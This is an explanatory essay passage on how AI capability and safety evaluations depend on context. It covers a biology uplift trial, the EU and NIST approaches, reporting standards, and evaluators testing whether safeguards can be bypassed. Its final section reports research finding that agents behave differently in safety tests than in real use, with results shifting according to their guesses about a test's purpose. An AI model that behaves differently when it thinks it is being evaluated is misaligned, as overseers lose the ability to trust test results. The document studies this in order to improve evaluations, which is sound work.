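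How an evaluator should treat safeguards depends on what the user can change, as with the chatbot whose filter blocked questions about chemistry. If the user can reach the model only through a company's website, the evaluator should leave the safeguards on and try to get around them. If the user has a copy of the model's parameters, the evaluator should test the model without safeguards.

A society's risk depends on how many people try to cause harm, how much the model raises their chance of success and how much harm a success would do. One user's uplift measures only the second of these, and a model can also increase the number of people who try.

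### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this kind of uplift in biology. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory side of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use leading language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

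The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, which is not a significant difference. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but that gap could be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also more likely to start tasks and got further in them. These analyses point to a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished.

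Completion rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also estimates what typical novices get from a model, whereas the definition of a model's value uses the best program a user could build. All the participants had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more skilled user might have gained more from the help or needed it less.

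Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an earlier OpenAI study for testing only the search for information, when a real attacker would also need a laboratory, equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues tested practical work but supplied the laboratory and materials, so their result provides little evidence about whether AI helps people obtain them. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They also tested models from mid-2025, and later models may give better advice or work with tools that automate part of the job.

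### How a law and a voluntary framework treat context

The European Union's AI Act classes many AI systems as high-risk because of their intended purpose, so a program that screens job applicants is subject to requirements that would not apply to the same model in a video game. For general-purpose models, the Act uses capability instead, and presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, whatever people later do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute such thresholds to treating safety as a property of models, and they called a similar figure of 10^26 rather arbitrary.

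The European Commission's 2025 voluntary code of practice for these models does take some account of deployment. It asks developers to elicit a model's abilities as effectively as a realistic attacker could, and to match the tools and scaffolds they expect in normal use. Safeguards have to withstand attempts to bypass them, and how strong they need to be depends partly on how the developer releases the model.

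In NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), the deploying organisation states its own objectives and follows four stages to build a test that suits them. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. This approach is close to scoring a program by its value to a named designer, but it leaves out people the organisation has no reason to consider, including anyone who steals the model.

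The two approaches also differ on what makes a safeguard good. The European code focuses mainly on whether attackers can get past it. In ARIA, NIST counted a safeguard as violated if the application released forbidden information or if it withheld permitted information. A chatbot that refused every question would resist any attacker, but it would fail NIST's test and be useless to its deployer.

### What would another deployer need to know?

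A test result is useful to a second deployer only if they can work out how their own situation differs. The report therefore has to describe the whole program: the model version, its instructions and tools, the computer it ran on, and the limits on time and tokens. Golev recommends publishing the full harness along with token use and waiting time. AISI follows part of this advice when it states the conditions of its estimates. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate that, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months.

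The evaluator should also state how many scaffolds they tried and whether the final score came from new tasks. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation, or whether a high score reflects a good scaffold or luck.

Results for each type of task are more useful than an average. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, it scores 60%. A deployer whose work is 80% routine can calculate an expected success rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, but only if the report gives the two rates separately. If people work with the program, the report should also give their level of experience, because a result for novices may not hold for experts.

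The report should also give the costs and the baseline used to calculate any saving. For dangerous capabilities, it should state which safeguards were active and who could remove them.

Even a complete description may not be enough if an agent behaves differently in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. One would expect the opposite from models that behave well only when someone is watching, and peralice found the opposite for Claude Fable 5.2, so a second deployer can't assume that the error always goes in the same direction.

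Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. But its success rate rose substantially when it was told the test's true purpose and fell when it was told a false one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. An evaluator can check for this by recording what agents write about the purpose of a test and comparing their behaviour with a sample from real use. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between behaviour in its own safety tests and in real use.
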